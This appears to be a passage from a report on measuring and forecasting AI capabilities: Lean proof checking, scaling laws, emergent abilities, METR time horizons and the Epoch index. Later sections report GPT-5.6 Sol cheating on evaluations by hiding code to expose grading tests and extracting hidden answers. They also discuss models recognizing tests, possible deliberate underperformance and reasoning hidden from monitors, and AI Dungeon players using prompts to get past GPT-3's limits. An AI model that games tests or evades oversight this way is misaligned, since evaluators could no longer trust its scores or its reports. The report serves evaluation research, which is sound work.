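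An official could keep adequate track of what AI could do long before every proof had been checked. The 127 problems with Lean code were already strong evidence that an unreleased model could do serious research, and OpenAI put the average computing time for a result at about three hours on its ChatGPT Pro service. It mattered greatly to specialists whether the other 245 proofs were sound, but the answer would hardly have changed that conclusion.

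### Would hard decisions arrive together?

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could cause so much technological change in a few years that governments would face a series of grave choices in quick succession. They worry that these choices could not wait, whereas mathematicians can leave a doubtful theorem alone for years. Their argument has five main premises.

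The first is that AI systems will be able to do the research people do now, including research on AI itself. The manuscripts support this, but mathematics is an unusually favorable case, because it needs no laboratory and a computer can check the answers. OpenAI's model also failed far more often than it succeeded. The company gave it about 4,000 problems and published results on 372, or 9%.

The second premise is that AI research effort would then grow far faster than the number of human researchers ever has, because companies can copy AI systems, run them on more chips and make them more efficient. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that a century of technological progress could take a decade or less. They accept that discoveries become harder as the easy ones run out, but they expect the growth in effort to outweigh this. A critic can reply that much research depends on slow physical processes,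 and that even very capable researchers can't shorten a trial that has to follow patients for five years. This is a strong objection to the claim that everything would speed up tenfold, but a few fields that depend mostly on computing could still move fast enough to cause problems.

Next, they argue that new technologies would bring hard choices. Their examples include new weapons of mass destruction, the use of AI to seize power, the moral status of digital minds and claims to resources in space. These choices need not all come at once. Governments could agree to postpone claims in space, for instance, while they dealt with weapons. That agreement would be simpler than a full settlement.

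The fourth premise is that human institutions would not speed up to match. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the past century compressed into ten years, while people think and deliberate no faster than they did. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted about 31 hours instead of 13 days. The example shows how time could run short, but it assumes that crises speed up with technology. In 1962, much of the timetable depended on how fast ships could sail and crews could build missile sites, and faster research alone would not have changed either.

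Finally, they argue that people cannot simply leave these problems for more capable AI systems to solve later. Some decisions would come before such systems existed or before anyone had reason to trust them, and some early mistakes, such as letting a small group take control, might be impossible to reverse. This premise is the hardest to dismiss because it requires only that some decisions be early and permanent. But Collingridge's dilemma is a reason not to prepare in detail, since preparations for a technology nobody has seen may be wrong.

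The full argument depends on all five premises, and the second is the most doubtful. A weaker version requires only that two or three important decisions arrive in the same few months, because they will then compete for the same ministers and advisers. The ten days in September suggest that this can happen without anything like a century of progress in a decade.

### Can AI do the checking?

AI might also shorten the backlog. In mathematics, it has made a great deal of progress in a few months at translating proofs into Lean. People used to do this by hand, which was slow and took expertise. In May 2026, Meta claimed to have used AI to translate 26 textbooks, but the work was full of errors, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. In September, Anthropic's agents translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and experts concluded that the translation worked. By November,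 Anthropic said the same job took 30 hours.

AI can also check older mathematics. A startup called Axiom Math formalized the classification of finite simple groups, a proof spread over tens of thousands of pages that nobody had fully understood. It reported 96 minor, correctable errors that human checkers had missed in 47 published papers.

Lean's kernel, a small core program that applies fixed rules of logic, makes the final check without relying on an AI model's judgment. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages so that comparing them is likely to expose a bug in any one. This matters when a proof is too long to read. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in roughly 17 million lines of Lean. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reported that the nonprofit that develops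 Lean declared "full confidence" in it the next day.

Lean can confirm that code proves something, but people still have to confirm that it proves what the paper claims. Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his colleagues found that the Lean code for OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid motion, did not match the accompanying paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code contains a valid solution, but a different one from the paper's. OpenAI said its models might have found two proofs.

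Experts can take some time to compare code with even one claim. On 26 October, OpenAI announced a result on Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Five outside physicists took until 10 November to satisfy themselves that the Lean version matched the problem. They said they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. At the same rate, one such committee would need ten years to check 245 problems. Most of the problems are surely simpler than Yang–Mills and many committees could work at once, but those 245 lacked the Lean code that the physicists started with.

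Lean also doesn't check whether a result is new or whether its author has credited others. Scientific American reported that experts spent days reading a paper of nearly 250 pages that OpenAI released in August, and decided that two of its most exciting results used earlier ideas without citing them properly. A language model might help find such earlier work, since GPT-5 had proved good at finding overlooked papers even when its makers misdescribed what it had done.

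Asking a language model to judge a proof directly is much less reliable. Lee showed one of the high-profile October results to GPT-5.6 Sol and got back the verdict that it was "a serious hallucination". Lee still needed an expert to find out whether the proof or the model's verdict was wrong.

AI can therefore raise the number of checks, but it also raises the number of claims. In the backlog model, an office that goes from 40 checks a month to 60 while claims stay at 50 clears its 120 waiting cases in a year. If AI instead doubles both the original 40 checks and the 50 claims, the backlog grows by 20 cases a month, up from 10.

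Outside mathematics, checking is harder to automate. No proof checker can establish that an agent will stay within its instructions or that a new model is safe to release. An AI reviewer can read test results and flag apparent problems, but people then have to check a sample of its judgments, including some cases it passed. If the reviewer resembles the model it is reviewing, both may miss the same fault.

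## Why AI developments surprise forecasters

People can check an AI result only once it exists, but a good forecast gives them time to prepare. Researchers can forecast quite precisely how well a larger model will predict text, but they are much worse at forecasting what it will be able to do.

### Predictable error, unpredictable abilities

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), most of them at Anthropic, described this combination in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*. A language model learns by guessing the next piece of a text, called a token, over and over. Its "loss" measures how wrong those guesses are on average. As developers add parameters, data and compute in the right proportions, the loss falls along a smooth curve. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used formula for it:

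loss = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵃ + *B*/*D*ᵇ

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the amount of training data. *E* is the error that remains however large the model gets. Researchers estimate the other constants from smaller models. If *a* were 0.3, for example, doubling the parameters would shrink the middle term by about 19%.

No one can tell from a falling loss when a model will learn to add. OpenAI released GPT-3 in several sizes in 2020. Versions with under 6 billion parameters got fewer than 1% of three-digit sums right, while the version with 13 billion got 8% right and the one with 175 billion got 80%. Google DeepMind's Gopher models showed a similar jump on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Those with under 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, where guessing would earn 25%, but the largest, with 280 billion, scored 60%.

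A model's loss can fall smoothly while specific abilities appear abruptly, because the loss is an average over many kinds of text. Three-digit sums make up a tiny part of that text, so a model can go from failing at them to mastering them while its average loss hardly changes. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to weather, which is harder to predict for one day than for a season.

They also thought that because the loss is predictable, a company can justify spending heavily on a larger model before knowing exactly what the model will do. The company may then release it without knowing most of its abilities, some of which could be harmful.

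### The dispute over sudden abilities

Later in 2022, Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of similar cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability "emergent" if larger models had it and smaller ones did not, so nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' results. On a graph, performance stays close to random guessing until the model reaches a certain size, then climbs.

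Experts can misread why a model fails. Even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3's developers suspected the model's design or training method, and suggested building a different kind of model. Google later got above-chance results by scaling up a model of much the same design.

Wei and colleagues already suspected that some jumps came from the scoring. If a long answer earns a point only when every part is right, the score can stay flat for a long time while the model gradually improves. They thought this was at best part of the explanation, because jumps also appeared on tasks where the model only had to choose a category.

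Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) made the scoring explanation central in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* Suppose an answer takes *n* steps, a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent. The chance that the whole answer is right is then

*p*ⁿ

For an answer of ten steps, modest gains on each step produce large gains in the score:

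| Chance of getting each step right | Average number of steps right | Answers with all ten steps right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% |

A small test makes the jump in scores look even sharper. A model that gets each step right half the time will get about one ten-step answer in a thousand right. On a test of 100 such questions it will usually score zero, so a reader may conclude that it has no ability.

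Schaeffer and colleagues tested this idea on GPT-3 models doing arithmetic. When they rescored the same answers with partial credit, the jump became a steady improvement. When they tested the models on more questions, even the small ones did better than chance. They also looked at abilities that others had labeled emergent in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of those abilities had appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scores. The researchers also made image-processing networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a strict enough score.

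The formula is only an approximation because it assumes that errors are independent, and Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that they are not. A model that gets 80% of steps right could also get 80% of whole answers right if its errors all fell in the same answers, whereas the formula gives 11%. Forecasting a score therefore requires knowing how errors cluster as well as how often they occur.

Partial credit can also hide what matters to a user. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) gives the example 4237 + 5487 = 9724. A model that answers 2724 is off by only one token, but its answer is wrong by 7,000. An accountant, or someone trying to run a program, needs the whole answer to be right. For them the jump from 11% to 60% is real, even if it came from steady underlying progress.

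### What later research settled

Few researchers now dispute that strict scoring and small tests create many apparent jumps, but it is unclear whether they create all of them. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment in which Du and others trained models of three sizes and scored them by the probability they gave to the right answer. Jumps still appeared when a model's loss fell below a certain level, whatever the model's size. Sun and Wang, however, compared thousands of public models on twelve benchmarks and found no sharp jumps. Their result does not refute Du's, because pooling so many different models could smooth out jumps that happen at a different size in each model family.

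Chance may explain some of the disagreement. Training starts from random numbers, and a different start can give a different model. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers trained many small models on tasks such as addition, changing only the random start. At many sizes, the models split into those that had learned the task well and those that had not. The researchers could plot either a sudden jump or a smooth rise in performance by choosing which random start to follow from size to size. According to Berti and colleagues, the share of models that succeeded rose gradually with size.

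If frontier models behave the same way, forecasters can at best predict the probability that a model will have a given ability. A company can't afford to train its largest model 200 times to see how often the ability appears. The experiments used small models and mostly artificial tasks, though, so chance may matter less at the frontier.

Partial credit hasn't made scores easy to predict either. To get a multiple-choice question right, a model has to give the right option a higher probability than any wrong one. A smaller model might give the right option 30% and no wrong option more than 25%, and so answer correctly. A larger model might give the right option 40% but one wrong option 45%, and so answer incorrectly despite being more confident in the right option. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf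 and colleagues measured how much this matters on a set of science questions. When they looked at the right answer alone, results on about 90% of the questions tracked compute closely. When they also took the wrong options into account, the share fell to about 40%. Giving partial credit for confidence did not restore the share to its earlier level.

Abilities that improve predictably may be in the minority. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18, or 39%. On the others, performance jumped, fluctuated, got worse or showed no trend. Small changes in the setup also affected how predictable the results were. Scores on a test of common sense rose and fell as the loss improved in one study, but followed a smooth curve in another with a slightly different setup.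 A forecaster who had seen only the second study would have been far too confident in predicting the results of the first.

Some of this unpredictability comes from poor experiments, which researchers can fix. In October 2026, Lourie, Cho and colleagues reported that the usual curve for loss appeared even in very small models, but only after a careful search for the best training settings. They could not see the curve when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size. It was visible but imprecise with 64, and accurate with 256. They still warn that small errors compound when researchers extend such a curve to much larger models, and that better scoring reduces but does not remove the irregularity in abilities.

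All of this research mainly concerns what models learn from predicting text. Recent models also get much of their ability from later training by trial and error and from spending longer on each answer. A formula based on the number of parameters and the amount of text covers neither, so it now explains less of what a new model can do than it did in 2022.

### How forecasts have turned out

Most forecasters don't rely on such a formula. They combine trends, news and judgment, and the best test of their method is whether their forecasts come true. The most famous forecasts can't be tested this way yet. They are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Nobody has a track record on an event that has not happened, as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence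 Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report mostly drafted by language models under their direction. The researchers add that being good at precise, short-term questions may not make someone good at vague, long-term ones.

Experts have underestimated AI progress on some short-term questions. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly asks panels of AI experts and skilled amateur forecasters for predictions. The median forecast for the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming benchmark, was 14%, but the actual score was 33%.

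The test had only 15 problems, so a score of 33% means five solved, and the panel's forecast of 14% would have meant about two. If every problem were equally hard, a model with a true success rate of 14% would still solve five or more about one time in twenty. The result is decent evidence that the panel was too cautious, but the test was too small to estimate the size of its error well.

The panels also forecast the best model's time horizon at the end of 2026, measured here as the length of task it would complete 80% of the time. That question is still open, but the institute has already said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. A second measure pointing the same way would be more persuasive than another 15 problems.

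Other forecasters have expected faster progress than occurred. The AI Futures Project, which published the AI 2027 scenario in April 2025, graded its predictions for that year in early 2026. On the measures it could quantify, progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, so a year of developments in the scenario would take about 18 months. The project judged most of its other predictions to be on track, but it was assessing its own forecasts, and those predictions leave more room for interpretation.

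The institute's panel could have underestimated progress while AI 2027 overestimated it, because AI 2027 described much faster progress than most experts expected. Someone who had read only AI 2027 would have found 2025 a little disappointing, while someone who had followed the expert panel would have found the programming result startling.

The forecasts behind AI 2027 have also changed more than once. By late 2025, according to Sarma and colleagues, Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his forecast from about 2027 to about 2030. A year later he thought an intelligence explosion likely in 2027 after all. Changing a forecast as evidence arrives is good practice, but an official who planned around any one of those dates would have had to redo the plan within months.

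Forecasts on the website Metaculus have also moved later. In 2023 its users expected the first "weakly general" AI around 2026, but by July 2026 their median date was August 2028. Part of the shift may come from the question, which requires a single system to pass a fixed list of tests, including one on the old video game Montezuma's Revenge. Companies have little reason to build a system for that list or test one on it.

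A forecast date that moves later is also weaker evidence of a mistake than it seems. Suppose forecasters think there is an even chance that something will happen within three years. Even if that estimate is sound, half the time the event won't happen by then. The forecasters then have to rule out the dates that have passed, so their new median date must be later. Judging Metaculus fairly would require looking at many questions together.

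People can also misjudge what today's AI does for them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* describes a 2025 trial in which METR gave 16 experienced programmers 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well, and chose at random which tasks they could use AI for. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it. Afterwards, they still believed it had cut their time by about 20%.

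METR's follow-up, published in early 2026, suggested a speedup instead. Programmers who returned from the first trial seemed to work about 18% faster with AI, and new recruits about 4% faster, though neither result ruled out a slowdown. METR considered the new figures unreliable because many programmers avoided submitting tasks they might have to do without AI. The missing tasks were probably among those where AI helped most, so the true gain may have been larger.

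The first trial shows that skilled people can be wrong about AI's effect on their own work, even after finishing it. This is a reason to be cautious about forecasts based on the gains that AI users report, including users inside AI companies. The tools have changed a great deal since the trial, so it doesn't show that AI still slows programmers down.

Longer forecasts depend even more on how people understand the question. Sarma and colleagues cite a large survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor. Automating every job also requires companies to adopt the machines, but a gap of 69 years is hard to explain by adoption alone. The 2047 date was also 13 years earlier than the median in a survey taken only a year before.

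### Three kinds of surprise

An AI development can surprise people because a known trend speeds up, because a model has an ability nobody was testing for, or because someone uses a known ability in an unexpected way. Better forecasting would help mainly with the first kind of surprise.

**A known trend moves faster than expected.** Small differences in growth rate soon produce large differences in results. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every seven months, it grows about elevenfold in two years. If it doubles every four months, it grows 64-fold. Sarma and colleagues report that the doubling time was about seven months from 2019 to 2025, but that recent data suggested it was shortening. AI agents could handle week-long projects by the late 2020s on the slower trend, or by late 2026 or early 2027 on the faster one. A forecaster who had followed the right measure could therefore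 still have been wrong by years. The Chinese company DeepSeek's January 2025 model similarly surprised many people, though the cost of matching an older model had been falling for years.

Forecasters can reduce such surprises by giving a range of growth rates, checking them against new results every month or two, and tracking several measures at once. Sarma and colleagues rate growth in compute and investment as more robust signals than any particular date for AGI. These signals are easy to count, but they measure the inputs to AI development rather than its results. An official could use them to decide when to examine new models more closely.

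**A model has an ability that nobody was testing for.** Forecasters can't put a probability on an ability they haven't thought of. Ganguli and colleagues tested language models as recommendation systems, which are normally specialized software. To their surprise, the models could make basic recommendations with very little help, though nobody had trained them for the task, and larger models did it better. Users can type anything into a model, so its developer can test only a small fraction of what they might ask, and an ability may stay unknown until somebody happens to ask for it.

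Some advance warning is still possible. Wei and colleagues listed dozens of tasks on which the largest models of 2022 did no better than chance, and thought new abilities were most likely to appear there. Evaluators could keep a similar list of dangerous tasks and test every new model on them. They would then find new abilities sooner after they appear, but only those on the list. For the rest, evaluators cannot rely on a panel of forecasters and need testers with varied expertise and enough time to explore a model freely.

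**Someone uses a known ability in an unexpected way.** Players of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3, found that the right prompts would make the game discuss anything they liked, which gave them a back door to the whole of GPT-3. The model's ability to write about many subjects was already well known, but its makers had not foreseen that people would reach it through a game.

A forecaster could have guessed that some players would misuse AI Dungeon, because users usually test a product's limits. It is much harder to guess which use will spread, because that depends on what a great many people think up. Developers can prepare by limiting what a product can do and by watching how people use it after release. In a case like this, they would learn more from a week of players' records than from another forecast of what the next model could do.

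## How capabilities are compared across companies, and where the measures fail

Evaluators can test a trained model instead of forecasting what it will do, but comparing it with other companies' models is harder. Two models may never have been given the same test, and a test that separates this year's models may be too easy for next year's. Two measures, the time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index, avoid these problems for a while.

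### Time horizons

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. When models succeed, they are usually several times faster than people. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), most of them at METR, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*.

"Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" uses 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can mark. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Writing a program to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and one of the longest, speeding up a tool that tests trading strategies, takes eight hours.

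To find these lengths, the researchers timed METR's staff on the shortest tasks and outside professionals on most of the others. The professionals had about five years' experience on average, used the same tools as the models, and earned bonuses for success and speed. The researchers took the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives less weight to very slow ones. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, compared with an ordinary average of two and a half.

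The choice of people to time matters more than the choice of average. On a few problems in METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. A task that takes a newcomer an hour may therefore take a maintainer a few minutes.

Each model then attempted each task about eight times, and the researchers counted every attempt as a success or a failure. Finally, they fitted a curve to each model's results:

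*p* = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ)

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes people time *t*, and *h* is the model's 50% horizon. The function σ turns any number into a probability and maps zero to 50%, so a task as long as *h* has even odds. The slope, β, determines how sharply success falls as tasks get longer.

The same curve gives the 80% horizon. A success rate of 80% means odds of four to one, which σ produces when *x* is the natural logarithm of 4. Setting β(log *h*₅₀ − log *h*₈₀) equal to log 4 gives

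*h*₅₀/*h*₈₀ = 4^(1/β)

The ratio of the two horizons therefore depends only on the slope. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of about four, so its slope was about 1. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The ratio of almost eleven implies a slope of about 0.58. The table compares Opus 4.5's curve with that of an imaginary model that has the same 50% horizon and a slope of 1.

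| Length of task for people | Opus 4.5, slope about 0.58 | Imaginary model, slope 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 91% | 98% |
| 27 minutes | 80% | 91% |
| 1 hour | 71% | 83% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% | 38% |
| 20 hours | 30% | 19% |

The imaginary model's 80% horizon would be 72 minutes. Opus 4.5's is much shorter because its success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer, so the decline has to start at shorter tasks.

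The Decoder noted that older models also had 80% horizons of about 27 minutes, and concluded that Opus 4.5 had improved mainly on longer tasks. The data don't fully support that conclusion, because the curve has only two adjustable numbers and its ends are not measured separately. One of the method's main developers, writing for METR (2026), explained that getting better at very long tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon by flattening the whole curve. Later figures for Opus 4.5 support his caution. On METR's revised set of tasks, its 50% horizon was almost unchanged at about 4.9 hours, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to 49 minutes (Metavert, *METR Benchmarking*).

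Tasks as long as a model's 50% horizon can also differ widely in how often the model completes them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks close to its horizon, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who knew which tasks it always completed could rely on it for those.

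### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI doesn't time anyone for its index. It works out how capable models are and how hard benchmarks are from the scores alone, using a method that Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows

score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope is steep if a benchmark's questions are all about equally hard, because a small gain in capability then takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them.

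Nobody can observe *C*, *D* or α directly, so the researchers estimated them from 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Their program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. It then adjusts them all together to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty for extreme values.

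Models that have taken several benchmarks connect those that have none in common. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 2:

| | Easier benchmark | Harder benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | Not tested |
| Model B | 88% | 50% |
| Model C | Not tested | 88% |

Since σ(2) is 0.88, a score of 88% puts a model one unit above the benchmark's difficulty. B is therefore one unit above A, and C is one unit above B, so C is two units more capable than A, although A and C never took the same test.

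The units are arbitrary, because adding 5 to every capability and difficulty would not change any prediction. The researchers set one old benchmark's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1, and Epoch rescales the results for its public index.

A single number leaves out what each company's models are good at. Anthropic's models did better on a coding benchmark than the formula predicted and worse on one that involves images, while some of Google's did the reverse. A hospital that wants a model to read scans could choose badly if it relied on the index. The index is also a poor guide to which company is ahead. In late 2025 the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of one another, while the frontier was rising by 0.55 units a year, so about four months of progress separated first place from tenth.

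### What they show on public models

Both measures show fast improvement, but the speed depends on the period. In January 2026, METR (2026) published doubling times for the best models' 50% horizon, using models released up to late 2025 and two versions of its task set:

| Models included | Original 170 tasks | Revised 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days, with original scores for the oldest models |
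| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The 89-day figure is the least certain because it uses the fewest models, and METR gives no margin of error for it.

Part of the apparent acceleration came from changing the tasks. On the revised set, the time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. This made the trend line steeper, even though the models themselves hadn't changed. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty.

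The Epoch index also shows faster progress from 2024. Ho and colleagues found that the frontier rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the later rate at about 15 points a year on the public scale, using data to December 2025. A more recent Epoch analysis, with data to 1 September 2026, gives 14 points a year since September 2024. For comparison, GPT-4 and GPT-5 are about 24 points apart.

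On Epoch's index, progress in the best public models did not clearly speed up again in 2026. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed relied partly on the company's own version of the index, which includes internal models, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The internal models are one reason for the difference, and the mix of tests may be another. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's version contains more coding and agent tasks, while Epoch's depends more on progress in mathematics.

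### Running out of hard tasks

Evaluators can measure a model's time horizon only if the model fails a fair number of the longer tasks. If it passes nearly all of them, they know that its horizon is long but not how long.

Suppose a model succeeds on 90% of 16-hour tasks and the evaluators have nothing longer to test it on. They would then have to extrapolate its 50% horizon from the formula, which gives 144 hours with a slope of 1 and more than 600 hours with a slope of 0.6.

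The best models got close to this position in early 2026. METR had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but had timed people on only five of them. It put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, at 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein warned that the measurement was "extremely noisy", according to Lee's *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). His colleague Joel Becker said they were "increasingly nervous" about the figures they were publishing, according to Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026). In March, METR (2026) corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons more than older models'. The correction lowered some horizons by as much as 20%.

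In May, METR added a notice to its public chart saying that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. According to Metavert, the chart's last logged update as of 6 October was from 8 May. Anyone who followed AI mainly through that chart would have seen no new public model for five months.

Adding longer tasks takes a lot of human work. Timing people for the original set took about 2,500 hours. If a month's work is 167 hours, timing three people on each of 30 month-long tasks would take about 15,000 hours, and some of those people would fail. The new tasks might also become too easy for models before anyone had finished timing people on them.

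Benchmarks that don't rely on human timing also become too easy. In July 2025, Epoch launched Tier 4, the hardest level of FrontierMath, its collection of difficult mathematics problems. The best model at the time solved about 5% of the tier's 50 problems. Fourteen months later, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated.

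The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch's correction in June 2026 dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. But errors can't explain most of the rise. Even if 42% of the Tier 4 problems were faulty and the best model of 2025 had really solved all of them, its true score would have been under 50%.

In late 2025, Ho and colleagues estimated that the hardest benchmarks were well beyond the best models, but warned that they had probably overestimated the difficulty. When nearly every model scores close to zero, the formula can't distinguish a benchmark slightly out of reach from one far out of reach. Benchmarks are therefore least informative when they are too hard or too easy, and Tier 4 went from too hard to too easy in little more than a year.

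### How scoring and set-up change the result

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. In one task the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the tests that would be used to mark it. In another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate of its horizon depended on what the evaluators did with such attempts:

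| How evaluators treated cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

None of the three rules for scoring attempts in which a model cheats is clearly right. Counting the attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving it out, which sounds fairest, left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most.

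METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. That conclusion may well be correct, but an evaluator who uses the trend to interpret a new model is less likely to notice a break in the trend.

A model's score also depends on the software around it, called a harness or scaffold, which gives it tools and manages what it remembers. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of interactive environments, all of which people can solve. In March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5%. In September, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI.

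The lower score is better for comparing companies, which is how the foundation uses it. A government that wants to know what people could do with Astra should pay more attention to the higher score, since users will also have OpenAI's features. A news report that gives only one score can make the model look either well short of human performance or equal to it.

Harnesses don't always affect results much. When METR changed its testing software, it ran five models on the same tasks with both versions. Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon went from 289 minutes to 270 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 to 164, both well within the margins of error. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that METR still underestimates the best models because it doesn't run them in the companies' own coding tools. An edit to the post acknowledges that METR had tried this with Opus 4.5.

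Some models may also have seen the answers. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that about a third of the tasks in HCAST, the collection from which METR took most of its longer tasks, have public solutions. People outside METR can't easily tell how many of those tasks are in the set used for the chart. *How to game the METR plot* adds that in 2025, when the best models' horizons were between one and four hours, only 14 tasks fell in that range. Their topics were public, so a company could raise its score by training on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to. With so few tasks, success on two or three more could change which company appeared to be ahead.

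### Models that recognize a test

Evaluators assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as elsewhere, but a model that detects a test could behave better than it would with ordinary users, or hide an ability that might lead its developer to restrict it. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment.

Evaluators have found much more evidence that models are aware of being tested than that they deliberately underperform. In 2025, METR had an AI system review the reasoning GPT-5 wrote out while it worked. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be deliberately underperforming, and also exposed many cases of cheating.

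This check depends on models continuing to write down what they are doing. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a test of how much Astra can work out without writing any reasoning first. Its 50% horizon, the time a person would need for tasks that Astra completes half the time, was probably between 15 and 40 minutes. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated 30 minutes for mathematics alone. Astra had nearly saturated that test too, so these figures are rough. As this ability grows, models can do more work without leaving any reasoning for evaluators to read.

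METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because that suggested OpenAI would also notice something worse. If the next model appears to cheat much less, it might be more honest or better at avoiding detection. METR thought no test before release could determine which, and that evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

### Do imperfect measures agree?

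One defense of these measures is that they agree despite having different faults. Ho and colleagues found that capability scores estimated from benchmarks explained about 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons. On both measures, the pace of progress also appears to have nearly doubled in 2024. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found horizons of 50 to 200 minutes for science questions, mathematics contests and software, all doubling every two to six months.

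The trend is also more reliable than any single point on it. If the tasks are too easy, every model's horizon comes out too long, but the slope of the line hardly changes. If every horizon were ten times too long, then with a doubling time of seven months, models would reach any given level about 23 months later than the chart shows. That error would matter to anyone planning for next year, but progress would still be fast.

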